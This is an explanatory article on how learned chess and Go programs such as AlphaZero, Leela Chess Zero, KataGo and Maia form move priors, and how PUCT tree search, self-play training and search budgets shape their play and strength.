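# Move preferences, search and playing style in learned chess and Go programs

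## What is a move preference in a learned game-playing program?

Learned game-playing programs play chess, Go and similar board games using a neural network for the judgement that programmers once wrote in by hand. Handwritten judgement worked well in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, scored positions by features that grandmasters had helped to design, and Stockfish, the leading chess engine, still used much the same method twenty years later. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found heuristics that worked for Go, so the knowledge had to come from machine learning, at first on databases of games and later on games that a program played against itself.

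DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the best-known of these programs: AlphaGo in 2016, AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and later that year AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by a single method. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, but two open-source programs follow its design. Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) is a volunteer project that Gary Linscott launched in 2018, starting from Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program Leela Zero. KataGo is a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Maia, from the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft Research, uses the same kind of network to predict human players' moves.

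In all of these programs, the network gives every legal move a probability before any search begins. "Move preference" mainly means this probability. A preference of 0.7 for a capture is the output of a calculation and doesn't imply that the program likes the move. The quantity it estimates depends entirely on how the network learned it, and differs a good deal between programs.

### The network and the search

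The network takes in a position and has two outputs. The policy head (or policy network) gives each legal move a probability, which is the move's prior. The value head estimates the game's result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's policy head for chess, which covers 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. AlphaZero's value head gives a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Leela's gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the simplest way to turn them into one number is to subtract the loss probability from the win probability.

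The network produces both outputs without searching future positions. The program does that with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of future positions one at a time. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes three repeating steps. First, the program starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. Next, the network evaluates that position once, producing a value and a prior for each legal move. Finally, the program goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move and using the new value to update the move's average. To choose each move on the way down, the program uses a rule called PUCT, which favours moves with a high average value, a high prior and few visits so far.

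When the search stops, the top of the tree holds a visit count for each legal move. Dividing each count by the total gives the visit distribution. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits.

### One turn of the self-play loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first priors are useless. They improve through self-play. Suppose it is White's turn in a training game. The network gives its priors, and the training code blends random noise into them (in AlphaGo Zero and KataGo the noise has a quarter of the weight), so that a move with a tiny prior still has some chance of a visit. The search runs 800 simulations and returns a visit distribution, π. The program draws a move at random in proportion to π and plays it. The same network then chooses Black's move in the same way.

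At the end of the game the program scores the final position by the rules: z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Each position from the game now has two labels, the visit distribution from the search at that point and the result as it turned out for the side to move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is its prior for move a, and the sum runs over all the moves. The first term shrinks as the value head gets closer to the actual result. The second is smallest when the priors equal the visit distribution. The third only keeps the weights from growing large. The new weights then guide the searches in the next games, and the loop goes round again. For chess, DeepMind ran it over 44 million games in about nine hours, on several thousand specialised chips.

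Training the network to match the search's visit distribution improves its priors, because that distribution usually picks much stronger moves than the priors the search started with. The next search then starts from the improved priors. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper. The loop uses no outside information except the rules of the game.

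The value head is harder to train. Each game has only one result, and every position in the game gets that result as its label, including good positions that a player later spoiled with a mistake. The games are also played between two copies of the program, with some randomness in the moves, so the value head estimates how such games tend to end rather than the result under perfect play.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) modifies the recipe for KataGo by forcing a minimum number of visits to every move that the search has tried at the top of the tree, so that a promising noise move is not dropped after one unlucky evaluation. Most noise moves are bad, so training on the raw visit counts would teach the network to give bad moves too much probability. Wu therefore subtracts the visits that the search would not have made under its ordinary rule and trains the policy head on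 the remaining counts.

### Prior, visit distribution and move played

People use "the program's preference" for the prior, the visit distribution and the move the program plays, which can all differ. As a small example, suppose a bishop gives check and White has exactly three legal replies. The priors and values are invented. The visits are roughly what the search rule would produce from them over 800 simulations, using the exploration constant that Wu gives for KataGo and holding each average value fixed.

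| Reply | Prior | Average value in the search | Visits | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the bishop | 0.70 | −0.30 | 50 | 6% |
| Block with the knight | 0.20 | +0.10 | 600 | 75% |
| Step aside with the king | 0.10 | +0.09 | 150 | 19% |

The prior favors the capture because it looks natural, but the search finds that it loses material a few moves later and gives the block more visits than any other move. The program therefore prefers the capture when preference is measured by the prior, and the block when it is measured by the visit distribution. In a match it plays the block. In an AlphaZero training game, the program draws its move in proportion to visits, so it steps the king aside about one time in five, even though neither the prior nor the search ranked that move first. (AlphaGo Zero drew moves this way only for the first 30 moves of each training game and played the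 most-visited move after that.) Anyone who infers a program's preferences from its training games should know which of these methods chose the moves.

The visit distribution also depends partly on the priors. The block and the king move have almost the same value, 0.10 against 0.09, but the block gets four times the visits. The difference in value accounts for a factor of two, and the difference in priors, 0.20 against 0.10, accounts for the other factor of two. Wu notes that if every move had the same value, the visits would be roughly proportional to the priors. Some of the old preference therefore survives the search and goes back into the training target.

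Training on this position would move the network's priors towards the visit shares, raising the prior for the block from 0.20 towards 0.75 and lowering the prior for the capture towards 0.06. The second term of the training formula is 1.66 with the current priors and would fall to 0.70 if they matched the visit shares exactly. This calculation does not use the move that the program played.

DeepMind's researchers distinguished these quantities from the beginning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) shows separate maps of the board for one position from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, then the European Go champion. The maps show the policy network's probabilities, the position values and the share of simulations that each move received, and the move AlphaGo chose is marked. The word "policy" can blur the distinction,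 because in reinforcement learning it can mean any way of choosing actions, including search. "Policy network" is a safer term because it means the part that gives the priors.

### Where a prior comes from

AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo learn their priors from self-play search. Each prior estimates how a search using a similar network would distribute its visits among the possible moves, after pruning in KataGo's case. It indicates which moves are good only as far as the search does. A move with a prior of 0.05 is not necessarily bad, because the search may concentrate its visits on a move that is only slightly better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) train current Leela networks outside the self-play loop, on a fixed set of self-play games, but the target is still the distribution of the search's playouts.

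The first AlphaGo learned its prior from human games. Its policy network trained on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, each paired with the move a strong human had played, and learned to predict the human's move in 57.0 per cent of positions it had not seen. A prior of this kind estimates how often players like those in the database choose each move. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network further by self-play to win games, and the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. The full program nevertheless played better with the original network as its prior, presumably, according to Silver and colleagues, because human choices spread over several promising moves while training to win concentrates on one.

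The AlphaGo Zero team gave two networks the same architecture and trained one on human games and the other by self-play. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. A network can therefore play better than another while predicting expert moves less accurately.

Imitating players of a particular strength requires a measure of strength, usually the Elo rating. Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as one and a draw as a half. This gives about 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points and 76 per cent for 200. Ratings change after every game, and they change more when the result is unexpected. Lichess, a free chess site whose game records several of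 these projects use, has a rating system descended from Elo. In 2020 the average rating there was 1525, and one player in ten was rated above 2000. Human ratings range from roughly 500 to 3000, according to Monroe and colleagues, though the exact figures depend on the population and the version of the system.

In Maia, a move's prior is an estimate of the chance that a player of a given rating will make that move, so a prior of 0.4 on a blunder can be correct. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks on Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and used the policy network alone, without tree search. Each network predicted moves best for players near its own band. Among versions of Stockfish, the one that searched deepest was the best predictor at almost every level, even for weak players. The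 latest version of Maia, Maia-3, takes both players' ratings as input and predicts the human's move 57.1 per cent of the time.

A prior can also come from another engine. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion labels, each a win percentage. Their main network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models), takes a position and one move and predicts the percentage Stockfish would give. To play, the program evaluates every legal move this way and picks the one with the highest prediction.

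That network gives each move a separate value, and its preference is the ranking of those values, so strictly speaking it has no prior. Only a variant that the team trained to copy Stockfish's first choice outputs probabilities over moves, and each probability is the chance that Stockfish puts that move first after 50 milliseconds. The value labels also reflect how Stockfish scores positions. Stockfish reports no ordinary score when it sees a forced checkmate, so the team recorded every such case as 100 per cent. A mate in two and a mate in nine therefore have the same label, and training does not teach the network to rank the quicker one higher.

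Ruoss and colleagues measured strength by Elo rating and by chess puzzles. They warned that Elo ratings from a tournament among programs are not directly comparable with ratings on Lichess. A puzzle is a position with a known correct sequence of moves. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by how often people solve it, and the 10,000 puzzles in this test were rated from 399 to 2867. The program got credit for a puzzle only if it reproduced the entire sequence. The score therefore depends only on the top-ranked move at each step, so a network that gives the right move a probability of 0.35 and a blunder 0.34 scores the same as one that gives the right move 0.99.

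## Do move preferences prune the search?

In a search, unlike in a puzzle test, the size of every prior matters, even a tiny one, because it affects how soon the program examines a move and how many visits the move gets after that. In this sense move preferences do prune the search, but softly, since a low prior delays a move without removing it. The pruning is also reversible, because a move can end up with most of the visits however small its prior was, as happened with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. How much the delay matters depends on the length of the search. If a move would first be examined after 12,000 visits, a search that stops at 800 never examines it.

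### Alpha-beta and Shannon's type B

Chess programmers were pruning long before anyone trained a policy network. They started with minimax, which follows every line to a fixed depth, scores the final positions, and works backwards on the assumption that White always picks the highest score and Black the lowest. Alpha-beta pruning makes this faster by skipping only branches that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose the program has found that move A gives White at least an equal position. It then considers move B, and the first Black reply it tries wins White's queen. The program can skip Black's other replies to B, because B is already worse than A even if none of them is stronger.

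How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which it tries the moves. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a search two moves deep for each side has 810,000 final positions. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta would have to score only about 1,800 of them. Move preferences are therefore useful here too, for choosing which move to try first. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't change its result.

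Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) distinguished two kinds of chess program. Type A examines every variation to a fixed depth. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each, and that the program would still play weakly. Type B, which is riskier, follows forcing lines until the position settles down and drops unpromising moves without examining them. It uses a function h(P, M) to decide whether a move M is worth exploring in a position P. Shannon wanted h to give high values to checks, captures and attacking moves. He also wanted the required value to rise with depth, so that the program would consider all of its own first moves but only the more forceful replies.

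A policy network is in effect a learned h(P, M), but the search uses the number differently. Shannon's program would permanently reject a move that fell below the threshold. He recognized the danger, writing that the screening "should not eliminate moves which merely look bad at first sight". His example was a move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it, which is often very strong because the capture doesn't work.

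According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms put type A ahead. Most engines since then have been closer to type A, with some selectivity added. Stockfish is one example, and *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes two of its shortcuts. Futility pruning drops the continuations of a position that looks much worse than the player's best alternative. Late move reductions search a move less deeply if it comes late in the program's ordering. Unlike pure alpha-beta, either shortcut can miss the best move. But Stockfish repeats its search to increasing depths and stops applying each pruning technique beyond a certain depth, so it eventually searches the lines it wrongly dropped and, given unlimited time, would find the best one.

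### The PUCT rule

PUCT has no threshold. At every position on the way down the tree, the program calculates a score for each legal move,

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

and follows the move with the highest score. Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move. P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits it has had, and N is the number of visits that all the moves in the position have had between them. The constant c sets how much the second term counts against the first.

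Q is higher for moves that have worked out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus proportional to the prior. Dividing by 1 + n shrinks a move's bonus each time the search visits that move. When the search visits other moves instead, √N increases and the bonus grows, with no upper limit. The search therefore eventually visits every move with a prior above zero.

The bishop check from the previous section illustrates the rule. After 800 visits, with Wu's constant of 1.1, the block scores 0.110 and the king move 0.111. The capture's average value has been poor for some time and is now −0.30, but its high prior (0.70) and low visit count (50) raise its score to 0.127, so it gets visit 801.

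### How long an unlikely move waits

Suppose a position has two legal moves and c = 2. The favourite's average value stays at 0.2 however often the search visits it, and the program gives the other, unvisited move a value of 0. These numbers are illustrative. In a real search, the favourite's value would change and there would be more than two candidates.

Suppose the unvisited move has a prior of 5 per cent. After N visits, all of them to the favourite, the scores are

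favourite: 0.2 + 2 × 0.95 × √N / (1 + N)

unvisited move: 0 + 2 × 0.05 × √N = 0.1√N

After 29 visits, the favourite still has the higher score, 0.541 to 0.539. One more visit lowers its score to 0.536 and raises the other move's to 0.548, and the search tries the other move for the first time.

The wait grows quickly as the prior falls, from about 260 visits at 1 per cent to about 11,900 at 0.1 per cent. By the time the search tries a very unlikely move, the favourite's own bonus has fallen nearly to zero, so the wait is close to (0.2 / 2P)². For such moves, cutting the prior to a tenth makes the wait almost a hundred times as long.

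Leela shortens the longest waits by flattening the priors before using them. It raises each prior to the power 1/τ, where τ is the policy temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the priors stay the same, and higher values narrow the gaps between them. In actual play Leela uses τ = 1.359, which turns a prior of 0.1 per cent into 0.62 per cent and cuts the wait from 11,900 visits to about 540.

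| Prior | First visit after about | Prior after flattening | First visit after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 10.3% | 12 |
| 1% | 260 | 3.3% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 11,900 | 0.62% | 540 |

Flattening the priors can reduce search depth in the main line. If one of 30 legal moves has a prior of 97.1 per cent and each of the others has 0.1 per cent, Leela's temperature raises the combined share of the other 29 from 2.9 per cent to 15.5 per cent. Most of those 29 moves are probably bad, and each visit to them leaves one fewer for the main line.

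Even a first visit may not be enough. Suppose the move with a 1 per cent prior is first visited after 260 simulations, and the network misjudges the resulting position, valuing it at −0.5. With the same constants, the second visit comes only after about 5,300 simulations. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021) report in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search* that PUCT often has this problem in practice, and can need an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when its first evaluations are misleading. PUCT is proven to find the best move given enough simulations, but the number needed can be far more than any game allows.

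### Assumed values, noise and forced exploration

The worked example counted the unvisited move as 0, the value of a draw. According to the Lc0 project, AlphaZero did the same. This choice makes the pruning depend on who is winning. If the favourite were worth −0.2 instead of 0.2, the move with a 0.1 per cent prior would get its first visit after about 80 visits instead of 11,900, because the assumed draw would be better than the favourite's value. So a program that uses a fixed 0 searches widely when it is losing and narrowly when it is winning, whatever its priors are.

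Leela uses a different assumption, called first-play urgency, which came from the Go program Leela Zero. It starts from the value of the current position and subtracts an amount that depends on the total prior of the moves already visited. The reasoning is that unexplored moves are probably worse than explored ones, because they have lower priors, and that they get worse as the search works its way down the list. Czech and colleagues' engine makes the harshest assumption of the three and counts an unvisited move as a loss, −1. In the worked example this would stretch the wait of the 1 per cent move from 260 visits to about 3,800. (Their engine uses a larger c and flattened priors, which shorten it again.)

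Self-play noise can bring a neglected move into the search much faster. When the noise has its usual quarter of the weight, a move with a 0.1 per cent prior that draws a fifth of the noise rises to about 5.1 per cent, and the search reaches it about as soon as any other 5 per cent move. This works well in training, where the program plays millions of games and needs to find a strong, unexpected move only occasionally for the move's prior to start rising. The noise is much less useful in a match because bad moves usually outnumber good ones, so, as Czech and colleagues point out, it mostly promotes a few unpromising moves. It also applies only at the top of the tree, so it doesn't help the search find a brilliant move three turns later.

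Czech and colleagues replace this noise with another kind of exploration. With a small probability, the program follows the best line found so far down to a random depth, usually a shallow one, and tries a move there that it has not yet visited. It doesn't pass the result back up to the positions above, because a random move would drag down the average value of a good line. A second rule, used about one time in a hundred, does the same but tries unvisited checks first, in order of their priors. Shannon also advised looking at every check.

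They measured the gains at five seconds per move. In crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, random exploration alone added about 100 Elo points, and all their changes together added about 310. In chess, all the changes together added about 69. They included a more efficient way of storing positions that the search can reach by several move orders, so the exploration rules produced only part of a fairly modest gain. The chess network had learned from human games, so the result may not carry over to a network whose priors come from self-play.

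### Visits as a compromise between value and prior

PUCT was developed more or less by trial and error. Grill and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that its visit distribution approximates the move probabilities that maximize average value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior.

The clearest derivation is in Frankston and Howard (2026), *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. Write y for a move's share of the visits, n/N. If we ignore the "1 +" in the denominator, its PUCT score is

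Q + (c/√N) · P/y

Now consider the quantity

F = Σ yQ − λ Σ P log(P/y), with λ = c/√N

where both sums run over all the legal moves. The first sum is the average value of choosing moves in proportion to y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of y from the prior, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when they are equal. The derivative of F with respect to one move's share is Q + λP/y, which is exactly that move's PUCT score. Visiting the move with the highest score therefore means adding a visit where F rises fastest. F reaches its maximum when nothing more can be gained by shifting visits from one move to another, and that happens when all the scores are equal. If u is their common value, each move's share is

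y = λP / (u − Q)

If all the moves have the same Q, the best distribution is the prior, as Wu observed. The penalty also explains why the pruning is soft. For a move with a prior above zero, log(P/y) goes to infinity as y goes to zero, so the best distribution never gives the move zero probability.

The weight λ determines how strongly the prior influences the search. Grill and colleagues' exact expression for it is c√N / (A + N), where N is the number of visits and A is the number of legal moves. It rises until N reaches A and then falls, although they call it a decreasing function of N. When N is much larger than A, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the visits roughly halves it.

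The two-move position with c = 2 also shows what this means for searches of different lengths, this time with the unlikely move as the better one. The favourite has a prior of 95 per cent and a value of 0.2, and the other move has a prior of 5 per cent and a value of 0.3. Suppose the search has estimated both values correctly.

A search of 10 visits mostly reproduces the network's prior. At 10 visits, λ is 0.53 and the formula gives the better move 6 per cent, which is close to its prior. The real search gives it no visits, since under the earlier assumptions it doesn't try the move until visit 30. In a position with 30 legal moves, a search of 10 visits must leave at least 20 of them untried, and it can only assign shares in steps of ten percentage points.

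At 800 visits, the length of AlphaZero's training searches, λ is 0.07 and the better move's share is 39 per cent. The program would still play the favourite in a match, because the better move overtakes it only after about 1,300 visits in total. In training, though, 39 per cent becomes the new target for the better move's prior, which was 5 per cent. The next version of the network therefore starts from a much better guess, and successive rounds of training can undo pruning that persists within a single search.

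At a million visits λ is 0.002 and the better move takes 98 per cent, so the prior has very little influence on the choice. It has somewhat more in AlphaZero, where c grows slowly with N, rising by only about 0.04 after 800 visits but by nearly 4 after a million. Grill and colleagues leave this growth out for simplicity.

However, N counts the visits to a single position, and a search of a million visits spreads them over an enormous tree. Most positions a few moves down get only a handful of visits. The search there behaves much as it does at 10 visits, and a low prior works almost like Shannon's threshold. A long search can therefore correct a bad prior for the move it is about to play but still overlook a strong move later in the line because that move's prior is just as bad.

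Grill and colleagues argue that visit counts are a poor record of what a short search has found. A promising move needs many more visits before the counts reflect its value, and training cannot improve the prior of a move the search never tried. They suggest calculating the ideal distribution directly from the values and using it in place of the counts. They tested this mostly on Atari video games, using MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns a model of its environment. In Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, their version learned faster and scored clearly higher with 5 simulations per step. With about 24 or more, the two versions performed similarly. At 5 simulations, most of the improvement came from the better training target. At 50 simulations, most came from using the new distribution inside the search, perhaps because positions deeper in the tree still have few visits.

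### Newer search rules

In PUCT the pull of the prior depends on how many visits there have been, and takes no account of how reliable the resulting values are. Recent proposals change that. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, starts from the complaint that nobody had derived PUCT from first principles, which made it hard to add priors to other, theoretically stronger search rules. He turns Grill and colleagues' argument around and uses it as a recipe for doing so. One of the rules he gets this way is

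Q + c₁ · P · σ · √N / (1 + n) + c₂ · P · log N / (1 + n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the values that the search has found below the move. If every line after a move comes out about the same, σ is small and the search soon stops checking. If the lines disagree wildly, the bonus stays high. The prior still multiplies both bonus terms, so an unlikely move still has to wait. Weichart reports that his rules match or beat their standard counterparts on a range of benchmarks at no extra computing cost, and that they need only three more lines of code.

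In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) deal with uncertainty later, when the program turns the search's values into a new policy. They multiply each move's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² is the expected variance of the true advantages (τ is not a temperature here). If the two variances are equal, the estimated advantage is halved. Less certain estimates therefore move the policy less far from the prior. They tested the method on chess and 9×9 Go in Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant designed for searches with few simulations, and in several programs that don't play board games. They report better performance overall.

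Frankston and Howard instead give the prior more control over which moves are searched. Their method drops PUCT. If a position is allotted 1,000 simulations, the program uses one to evaluate the position and divides the other 999 among the moves in proportion to their priors. It does the same at each resulting position. After allocating all the simulations, it calculates values and improved policies from the bottom of the tree up, using Grill and colleagues' formula. Because the shape of the tree doesn't depend on the calculated values, the network can evaluate positions in large batches. In Othello, a search of 1,024 simulations from one position took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390.

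The effect on pruning is mixed. A move with a prior of 0.1 per cent can expect one simulation in the first thousand, much sooner than the 11,900 visits of the worked example. But if that simulation finds the move is good, the search can't respond by giving it more. A sequence of two moves that each have that prior gets about one simulation in a million. Frankston and Howard accept this loss of adaptiveness for the sake of speed, and say that in Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello their networks reached the same quality in about a third of the training time. They didn't test chess, which has many more lines where the outcome depends on one unlikely move.

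### Plaskett's puzzle

One chess position shows how much a wrong move preference can harm a search. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and it became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White starts with a knight check, Nf6+, and two moves later gives a bishop check that lets Black take the knight, although White is already behind in material. The sacrifice is meant to force checkmate on move 15. In 2021 Maharaj and colleagues gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela. They used a corrected version for the main comparison, because the original allows Black to escape the mate.

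Stockfish found the mate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary Intel i5 processor, after searching some 1.9 billion positions. Shortcuts in its search probably delayed it. The mate is 30 half-moves deep, but Stockfish reported a depth of 37 before finding it. Maharaj and colleagues suspect that the bishop check came near the end of Stockfish's move list, so late move reductions repeatedly made the search after that move shallower.

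Leela had not found the mate after 60 million positions. That is far fewer than Stockfish searched, but Leela's positions cost much more to evaluate. Going by the hardware that a leading engine tournament treats as fair, Maharaj and colleagues calculate that Leela had about 34 times as much computing power. Its policy network gave Nf6+ a prior of 7.4 per cent and another knight move, the capture Nxe3, 15.8 per cent. The search then spent 92.5 per cent of its positions on Nxe3 and 7.4 per cent on Nf6+. (Oddly, the paper's list of Leela's five highest-rated moves leaves out Nxe3.)

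The priors at the top of the tree explain only a small part of the difference in visits. Nxe3 had about twice the prior of Nf6+ but more than twelve times the visits. By the formula for visit shares, the remaining factor of about six must come from the values, which were low for the lines after Nf6+. They stayed low because White is losing in nearly all of those lines, and the sacrifice gets a high value only once the search reaches the mate at the end. To get there, the search has to choose one unlikely move after another, the kind of move Shannon worried about, several turns deep in positions with few visits, where priors count the most.

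Even so, the pruning only delayed the mate's discovery. When Maharaj and colleagues played Nf6+ and had Leela search from there, it found the mate after 5.5 million positions. Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point. In the failed search, Leela had already searched about 4.4 million positions after Nf6+. If the search after Nf6+ runs much the same way in both cases, 75 to 90 million positions in total might have been enough to find the mate.

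This was a single puzzle, and both engines have changed since 2021. Leela now uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network, so its earlier priors and its fruitless search of 60 million positions may not reflect how the current program behaves.

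## How good are the preferences without search?

Plaskett's puzzle is an extreme case. In most positions the move with the highest prior is sound, and a program that always plays it, without search, can beat nearly all human players at chess or Go. The quality of a prior is hard to quantify because a prior is a distribution over all the legal moves, and each of the usual measures covers only part of it.

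### Ways to measure a prior

The most direct measure is a rating for searchless play. The program normally plays the move with the highest prior, so the rating ignores how high that prior was and how the network spread the remaining probability. These probabilities strongly affect the rating if the program instead picks its moves at random in proportion to their priors. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) had a Leela network play this way with its raw priors and with a sharpened version that kept the same ranking of moves. Sharpening alone raised its rating by about 361 Elo points.

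Agreement is a measure that takes less work. It is the share of positions in which the prior's top move is also the move that a search, or a stronger engine, would choose. It treats all disagreements alike, whether the network picked an equally good move or gave away its queen. Even an ideal network would score well under 100 per cent because, according to Monroe and colleagues, many positions have several best moves and Leela's self-play is partly random.

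The rank of the search's chosen move in the prior shows how near a miss was. Miłosz and colleagues measured a similar rank on puzzles, using the known solution in place of a search's choice. Their Leela network put a wrong move first in 6,840 of 231,739 positions, and ranked the solution second in 71 per cent of those. But rank does not show how large a move's prior is, and a second-ranked move might have a prior of 40 per cent or 0.4 per cent. In the two-move example of the previous section, the search would reach the 40 per cent move almost at once and the 0.4 per cent move after about 1,000 visits.

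Kendall's τ compares the whole ranking with a reference ranking. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Ruoss and colleagues used it alongside agreement to compare small versions of their searchless transformer. The version that predicted a value for every move agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 63.0 per cent of positions, against 56.7 per cent for the version trained to copy that choice. The value version led by more on the other two measures, with a τ of 0.26 against 0.12 and 83 per cent of the puzzles solved against 66. Copying only the first choice teaches a network very little about how to order the other moves. It also provides one training label per position instead of one per legal move, which Ruoss and colleagues think explains much of the difference.

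The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the visit distribution takes the sizes into account. If π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is its prior, the divergence is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)) over all the moves. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 of its visits. The three terms are

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = −0.220

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.593

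0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

and the total is about 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The order of the two distributions matters. Measured the other way round, as in the penalty that PUCT approximates, the divergence is 0.40.

AlphaZero's training reduces the same quantity. The policy term in its training formula equals this divergence plus the entropy of the visit distribution, which the network can't change. In the bishop-check example, the term was 1.66 nats and the entropy was 0.70, so the divergence was 0.96. For comparison, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a software fault that corrupted the fast copy of a network used for self-play. The faulty copy's move probabilities diverged from the original's by about 1.05 nats, and a repaired copy's by 0.0012.

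The divergence can be small even when the prior is poor. The search may have been too short to move far from the prior, as with the 10-visit search in the previous section, or both may be wrong in the same way. Agreement and rank have this weakness too whenever the reference is the program's own search.

Of these references, only endgame tablebases are certain to be right. They now include every chess position with up to seven pieces, and they record whether each legal move wins, draws or loses with perfect play. But they cover only the last stage of the game, so a network could agree with them almost perfectly and still misjudge middlegames.

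### Strength against search budget

Braun's project, published in September 2026, clearly measures how much search adds in chess. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style network from random weights in two and a half days, on one machine with eight gaming graphics cards. The network has 6.3 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested. It then played Stockfish 13, which was limited to searching a fixed number of positions per move. Each match had 100 games, from 50 openings played once with each colour. For each of the network's search budgets, Braun ran matches against Stockfish at two different limits. He calculated the network's rating from the closer match, using published ratings for Stockfish at those limits.

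| Simulations per move | Rating | 95% interval | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest prior) | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations produced half of the total 1,593-point gain, and each tenfold increase after that added less than the one before. Running simulations in parallel may explain some of the flattening. The program ran four at a time at 10,000 simulations and sixteen at a time at 100,000, so each path was chosen without the results of the others still in progress. Draws may also have contributed, since they became common (56 of the 100 games in the closer match at the highest budget), which leaves less room for extra strength to raise the score. The searchless rating is also a little uncertain,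 since the other match put it at 1,717.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much KataGo gains from search, using games among KataGo networks at different search budgets. Eight playouts per move (a playout is one simulation) added about 325 Elo points to the strongest network of the time, and 512 playouts added about 1,762. The paper describes strength as roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of visits. The gain between 8 and 512 playouts averages about 240 points per doubling. For an older KataGo network, the paper extrapolates a gain of 834 points from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, or about 150 per doubling. Returns therefore probably diminish in Go too, but more slowly than in Braun's chess matches.

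Wang and colleagues also estimated how the searchless network would rank among human professionals. They started from ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 players, and assumed that it would win at least 90 per cent of games against the best human. They then linked it to the searchless network through a series of matches between programs. In one of these, the searchless network won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo with 1,600 visits. They estimated the searchless network's rating at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, on a scale where the top human had 3,845. With 512 playouts, the estimate rises to about 4,500.

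The estimate assumes that Elo differences add up across the whole chain, which is not true of the paper's main subject, opponents that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. The estimate does have some independent support from an online Go server, where a slightly earlier KataGo network without search ranked about level with a top-100 European player. Elsewhere the paper calls the searchless network competitive with top professionals, which is a stronger claim than either estimate supports.

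### Searchless chess networks

Chess networks much stronger than Braun's exist, and two groups have rated them in tournaments. Ruoss and colleagues played 400 games between each pair of programs. Monroe and colleagues later played 200 games per pair and set their rating scale by giving the largest transformer from Ruoss and colleagues its earlier rating of 2299.

| Network | Highest prior | Highest value | 400 simulations |
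|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, convolutional (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, convolutional (Monroe and colleagues) | 2096 | 2168 | not tested |
| Leela, Chessformer (Monroe and colleagues) | 2374 | 2466 | not tested |
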